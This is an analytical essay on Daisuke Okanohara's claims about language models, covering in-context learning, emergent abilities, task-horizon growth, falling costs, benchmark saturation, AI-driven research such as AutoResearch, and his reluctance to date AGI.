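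Scoring does not explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a certain value, even when the score gave credit for partial progress. Ruan and colleagues, whose chart Okanohara used in 2026, found that several supposedly emergent skills follow a smooth S-curve that researchers can predict from weaker models.

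Okanohara's "certain scale" is therefore a fair description of what a user sees, because a model that usually gets five steps right is no use to someone who needs ten. But any threshold would depend on the task, how it is scored and the quality of the training, as well as on the model's size. His 2026 statement that various abilities rise as training proceeds is safer, because it does not commit him to sudden jumps.

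### Learning from the prompt

A user can show a model a few examples of an unfamiliar task and get it to continue the pattern. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Okanohara compared it to a process in the brain, which he said holds short-term memories and adapts to context by temporarily changing the strength of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He wrote that self-attention performs a similar function in the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT.

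In self-attention, the network turns each word into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current word's query with the keys of the words before it, and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Okanohara cited von Oswald and colleagues (2022), who showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that this sum can do the work of one step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in training. Suppose the prompt gives n pairs of numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, and the task is to find a weight w such that w × xᵢ is close to yᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η on half the average squared error gives:

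w = (η / n) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for a new number x is then:

w × x = (η / n) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ × x)

The second formula is also a simple form of attention, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value. If the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the query is 3, a step size of 0.4 gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. The layer has in effect learned the rule "double it". The weight w = 2 exists only while the network processes that prompt, which makes the comparison with temporary changes in synapses attractive.

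Von Oswald and colleagues first constructed such a layer by hand and then found that small networks trained on problems of this sort arrived at nearly the same solution. But their study used a simplified form of attention and simple numerical tasks. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) compared the two processes in a full-sized language model and found that they behaved differently, for example when the order of the examples changed. Okanohara offered his comparison only as an analogy of function, and it works as one.

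He cited Hahn and Goyal (2023), *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, as proof of a broader claim, that a Transformer trained by gradient descent can acquire rules for combining parts and for recursion, in which a rule applies to its own output. Ordinary text constantly reuses the same operations on new material. A list that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo repeats the operation "capital of", and a model that predicts such lists well has to work out the operation from the first few entries. Hahn and Goyal proved a limit on the errors such a predictor makes, provided that its training text contains enough of this structure. Okanohara overstated the result, because the proof concerns a predictor that has already captured the statistics of its text. Hahn and Goyal's evidence about actual training comes from their experiments with small Transformers.

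Okanohara wrote that the models can handle only limited levels of recursion and complexity, and that they sometimes memorise small patterns and apply those instead of working out a rule. He was less careful about reasoning in general, writing that a model generating one word after another can imitate any computer. His source, Malach (2023), proved this in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* for models trained on text that spells out the intermediate steps, which much human writing skips.

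### From "as if" to understanding

In 2023 Okanohara wrote that ChatGPT seemed "as if" it understood the concepts behind language (in translation). In his 2026 Ministry of Finance slides, he emphatically denied that a language model merely parrots. He said that next-word prediction is a set of exercises for training intelligence, and that by learning to solve them the model comes to understand language and the concepts behind it.

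The change is smaller than these two phrases suggest. In the 2023 commentary, he also stated flatly that models acquire the meanings of words and sentences, and the rules for combining them, as a by-product of prediction. The tone may differ partly because he was replying to a linguist in a science journal in 2023 and explaining AI to officials in 2026. Still, he had dropped the qualification by 2026, and he gave no new experiment on his slide as a reason.

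Okanohara offered a thought experiment in which an AI has read a detective novel up to the line where the detective announces that the culprit is about to be named. If the AI can predict the next word, Okanohara said, it has understood the whole novel and made the inference as well.

Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had used the same example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, on 15 March 2023. Alan Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), includes it, but NVIDIA's own report of the event, *AI Opener* (2023), does not. Okanohara credited nobody for the example. He quoted Sutskever on another subject later in the same slides, so Okanohara may well have got it from him, directly or at second hand, but there is no proof. Sutskever treated understanding more as a matter of degree than Okanohara did, saying that it increases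 as prediction improves. He also told Huang that the models' reasoning did not yet match their other abilities.

The example shows well that "only predicting the next word" can be a very demanding task. It does not show that any model can do it, or that a correct name proves understanding. A model's training data may have included the novel, or a review that gives away the ending. The model may also have learned that the culprit in such books is rarely the first suspect.

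Training also gives little direct reward for solving the murder. If eight suspects are equally likely, identifying the murderer reduces the model's penalty by at most 3 bits. Over a novel of 100,000 words, that is 0.00003 bits per word, far less than a model gains from slightly better grammar. Okanohara's argument therefore holds only if the same skill improves prediction elsewhere. It plausibly does, since keeping track of who knows what, and who is lying, helps to predict dialogue and events throughout the book and in many other texts.

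Gupta (2025) turned the thought experiment into a test in *WHODUNIT*, using mystery novels and stories that are out of copyright. Models from OpenAI read each story and named the culprit. To see whether they were relying on memory, Gupta swapped the characters' names or replaced them with those of famous people, real and fictional. The models did well on the original texts, but their accuracy fell with some of the replacements, especially widely known names. New names should not affect a reader who has followed the clues, so the drop suggests that the models relied partly on associations with the names. But these models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning models available when Okanohara gave his talk. Masaki Murata of Tottori University ran a weaker test, described in *ChatGPTを用いた小説関連研究* (Research on novels using ChatGPT). ChatGPT wrote the plot summaries from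 which it then had to identify the culprit, so it could have included the solution in them. A fairer test would use an unpublished novel and ask the model which clues led it to its answer.

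## How fast does he expect AI to advance, and has he dated AGI?

Okanohara expects AI to advance quickly and steadily. In April 2026 he told the Ministry of Finance's institute that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months, and that the price of a given level of ability was falling at least 100-fold a year. He is not known to have publicly given a date for AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence.

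### From a ten-year forecast to a three-year target

In his December 2023 Kagaku commentary, Okanohara predicted that AI would very probably keep improving over the next ten years. He didn't specify a task or an amount of improvement, so the forecast was almost certain to come true.

He was far more specific five months later, on 14 May 2024, when he presented *今後の生成AIに必要な研究開発* (Research and development that generative AI will need) to an education ministry panel on research priorities. He wrote that language models still lacked the reasoning, expert knowledge and common sense for specialist work. But he called it a realistic goal to build, within three years (by May 2027), AI that could pass nine Japanese professional examinations, including those for doctors, lawyers, patent attorneys, accountants and pharmacists. By April 2026 he was reporting that AI had reached the pass mark in the national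 examinations for doctors and accountants, and in the University of Tokyo's entrance examination.

He allowed ten years for AI to support half of the work in those professions, because he saw a large gap between passing an examination and doing the job. He expected AI to take over particular tasks and leave the jobs in place, so that a professional could finish today's work with half the effort. Both dates were targets for what he thought Japan could achieve if it tried, not forecasts of what would happen anyway. He set them in a proposal for publicly supported research, and in the same slides he offered his company's help in building the models.

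At a trade fair later that month, in *生成AIの進化と今後の展望* (The evolution and outlook of generative AI), he said it would not be surprising if a model as good as GPT-4 ran on a phone within another year. He said developers knew how to reach GPT-4's level, but the next scale up was "unknown territory" (in translation).

### Small steps

Okanohara told the trade fair that AI was improving through small gains that added up, without big discontinuous jumps. He still held that view in 2026. Early in his Ministry of Finance slides, he asked the audience to identify a 2013 AI's drawing of a horse, then showed them a 2026 AI's version. But he described progress between such points as gradual and predictable, with some scatter.

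His evidence was the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, which is a weighted average of scores on science, programming and mathematics tests. The average rises more smoothly than the individual scores when they jump at different times, such as one going from 20% to 80% in spring and another in autumn. A steady index is therefore good evidence about the general pace, but a company waiting for AI to master a particular job could still see no progress for a long time and then a sudden change.

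He attributed the speed to growth in computation and training data and to the number of people doing research. He estimated that researchers publish several hundred thousand papers a year, up from his 2024 estimate of 100,000, and release hundreds of results and programs every day. Most papers change nothing, so the count is a crude measure of progress, but with so many people trying different things, progress does not depend on one method. This helps to explain why he expects gains to continue even though he thinks pre-training is levelling off.

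### Tasks that take people days

Okanohara's most testable figure concerns the task horizon, the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given probability. He said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that this length was doubling every four months. After m months the horizon in hours would be:

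H(m) = 12 × 2^(m/4)

That gives 48 hours in December 2026 and 96 hours in April 2027, or 6 and 12 eight-hour working days. Counting from February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, would raise the December figure to about 68 hours.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has estimated it for cybersecurity tasks. Naoaki Okazaki, a Japanese researcher on language processing, reproduced its chart in a July 2026 lecture. The institute's estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Applied to Okanohara's starting point, the three rates lead to quite different places:

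| Doubling time | December 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Okanohara) | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| 4.7 months | 39 hours | 70 hours |
| 8 months | 24 hours | 34 hours |

The institute's two estimates, made only three months apart, also show how quickly new models can change the measured trend. Cybersecurity is only one field, so its rate may differ from that of software in general.

Later evidence suggests that a doubling time of four months may be too long for one leading company. METR, a research organisation that measures task horizons, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the horizon doubled every four months in that earlier period, twice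 the pace would mean doubling every two months, and a horizon of 12 hours in April would reach 192 hours by December. This is only an illustration, because METR estimated the rate of improvement and did not measure a 192-hour horizon. Horizons that long are also hard to check, because somebody has to find skilled people to do week-long tasks and time them.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a business. If a project has three 12-hour tasks in a row and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, it will complete the project about one time in eight. A user who checks the work after each task and reruns any that failed will do much better.

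Okanohara put China a few months behind the United States in AI, and Japan, South Korea, France and others about a year behind. At his rate of three doublings a year, models from a country a year behind would have one eighth of the leaders' task horizon.

### Ten thousand yen this year, ten yen next year

Okanohara said that the cost of providing the same level of intelligence falls each year to between a hundredth and a thousandth of what it was. His example of the faster rate was something that costs 10,000 yen now and 10 yen a year later. At these rates, the cost would halve about every 37 to 55 days.

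Elsewhere in the slides he put current prices at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. A hundredfold fall would cut the price of a $25 model's ability to 25 cents, within the range developers already charge for weaker models. A thousandfold fall would cut it to 2.5 cents, a quarter of the lowest price he listed. The slower rate is therefore more plausible as a general rule. The cost of a job also depends on more than the price per token, because a reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens before it answers.

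Lower prices don't necessarily mean that customers will spend less. Okanohara also reported that Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing more than tenfold a year. As old abilities get cheaper, customers evidently buy newer ones and use more of them. But they can only buy newer abilities that developers are willing to sell. He suspected that developers would keep many future models private, as Anthropic was then doing with Claude Mythos because of its skill in cybersecurity.

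### Can AI do anything that can be measured?

Okanohara said that whatever benchmark people make, AI will have nearly saturated it a year later, meaning that scores will be too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones. He added that AI could now do anything whose final result can be measured.

His own slides included a test that was far from saturated at the score he quoted. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of extremely hard questions from about 1,000 researchers, one of which asks for a translation of an inscription from a Roman-era tombstone. He gave a score of 21%, by OpenAI's o3-pro, but the figure was out of date because OpenAI had released that model ten months before his talk.

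The ARC-AGI tests support him better. Their puzzles require working out an unfamiliar rule, which people can do without special knowledge. On the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. These results, 18 months apart, fit his claim only if most of the rise came early.

Scores rose faster on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3*. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Eight months later Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the adapted setup, which shows what the model can do with suitable help, the test is saturated and Okanohara's forecast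 has held up well. The standard setup is closer to showing what the model does without that help. The test is not yet saturated on that setup, but the year is not over.

A saturated benchmark can still hide failures. Kelly and colleagues at Google argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do, which conceals its worst performance. They built *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) from 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Independent errors alone could cause this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images,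 and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

Taken literally, the claim about measurable results is false. A computer could check a formal proof that settles P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, but the question is still open. Measurement helps most when it is cheap, fast and shows partial progress. Measuring a program's running time meets all three conditions. A new drug's effect on survival can also be measured, but only after years of trials, so a model cannot make a million attempts to improve it. As a looser guide to where AI will improve first, the claim follows naturally from Okanohara's account of reinforcement learning, which depends on results that a program can check.

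### Research while people sleep

One of the clearest changes in Okanohara's expectations is about AI doing research itself. In May 2024 he told the education ministry's panel that helping researchers was a more realistic aim. By April 2026 he was telling the finance ministry's institute that language models were improving the training of language models by themselves while people slept.

His example was AutoResearch, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. A person writes instructions in ordinary language and gives an AI agent a small program that trains a language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for about five minutes and measures how well it predicts text. If the result is better, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. It can run about 100 experiments in a night. Okanohara quoted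 the part of the instructions that forbids the agent to ask whether to continue, since the person may be asleep.

AutoResearch suits AI unusually well because each experiment is short and produces a single number. But a change that helps in a five-minute run may do nothing in one that lasts months. Trying 100 changes also makes it more likely that one will look good by luck. Someone still has to repeat the best results at a larger scale, where each test costs far more.

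Evidence from the leading companies differs on how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR thought that most of the acceleration at Anthropic probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. About 88% of code changes there still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But in an interview that The News International reported on at the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains.

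Simple arithmetic explains how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes only 1.4 times faster. To double the project's speed, AI working at the same rate would have to take over about 56% of the work, including some of the planning of experiments and the interpretation of results.

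Okanohara did not say whether research by AI would make his trends steeper. A four-month doubling is a constant rate of growth, but the doubling time should shrink if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this may have happened. Shortages of computing power and electricity, which Okanohara expects to continue, would counteract any such acceleration.

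### No date for AGI

Others have been much more willing to talk about such a turning point. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Google's leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis had said we were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. Okanohara's audience at the Ministry of Finance may have expected something similar, because Shota Imai, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, had listed prominent figures' dates for AGI in the same seminar series in June 2025.

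Okanohara did not give the ministry's institute a date for AGI. He also gave none in his 2023 talk to game developers, the Kagaku commentary, the two sets of slides from May 2024 or the Gakusei Shinbun interview. In the commentary he cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4 could be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. He cited it only as evidence of the abilities that models gain from next-word prediction, and did not comment on its argument about AGI. He may have discussed AGI in his books, his magazine column or his many social media posts, so these sources don't show that he has no view on it.

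His dated targets are not an AGI forecast either, because an AI could pass all nine professional examinations and still be unable to run a law office for a week. He did tell the ministry's institute that AI was already cleverer than people in many fields, but he supported this with test results and also described much work that people would still have to do.

### What people still have to do

In 2024 Okanohara told the trade fair that AI was good at handling existing information and that opening up new worlds would remain people's role. AutoResearch fits badly with this division, since the agent looks for improvements that nobody has given it. By 2026 he was describing people mainly as managers of AI.

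People decide what they want and what they want to avoid, and turn both into instructions. Once they have expressed the goals and constraints as numbers that a program can evaluate, he said, AI can do the optimising on its own. They also divide large jobs into suitable tasks, because a big job is hard to hand over whole. While the AI works, they check what it is doing and step in where necessary, so it needs to report its actions in a form they can follow.

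He was most emphatic that an organisation has to decide in advance what each AI system may see and do, because AI uses whatever data it can reach and treats confidential and public information alike. He called OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts, convenient but very dangerous.

By his own figures, some of this work will soon change. If the task horizon grows from 12 hours to 96 in a year, people can divide projects into far fewer pieces, but they will have fewer chances to catch mistakes between pieces. The need to control access does not shrink in the same way, because an agent that works alone for two weeks can do more harm with a misplaced password than one that stops after an afternoon.
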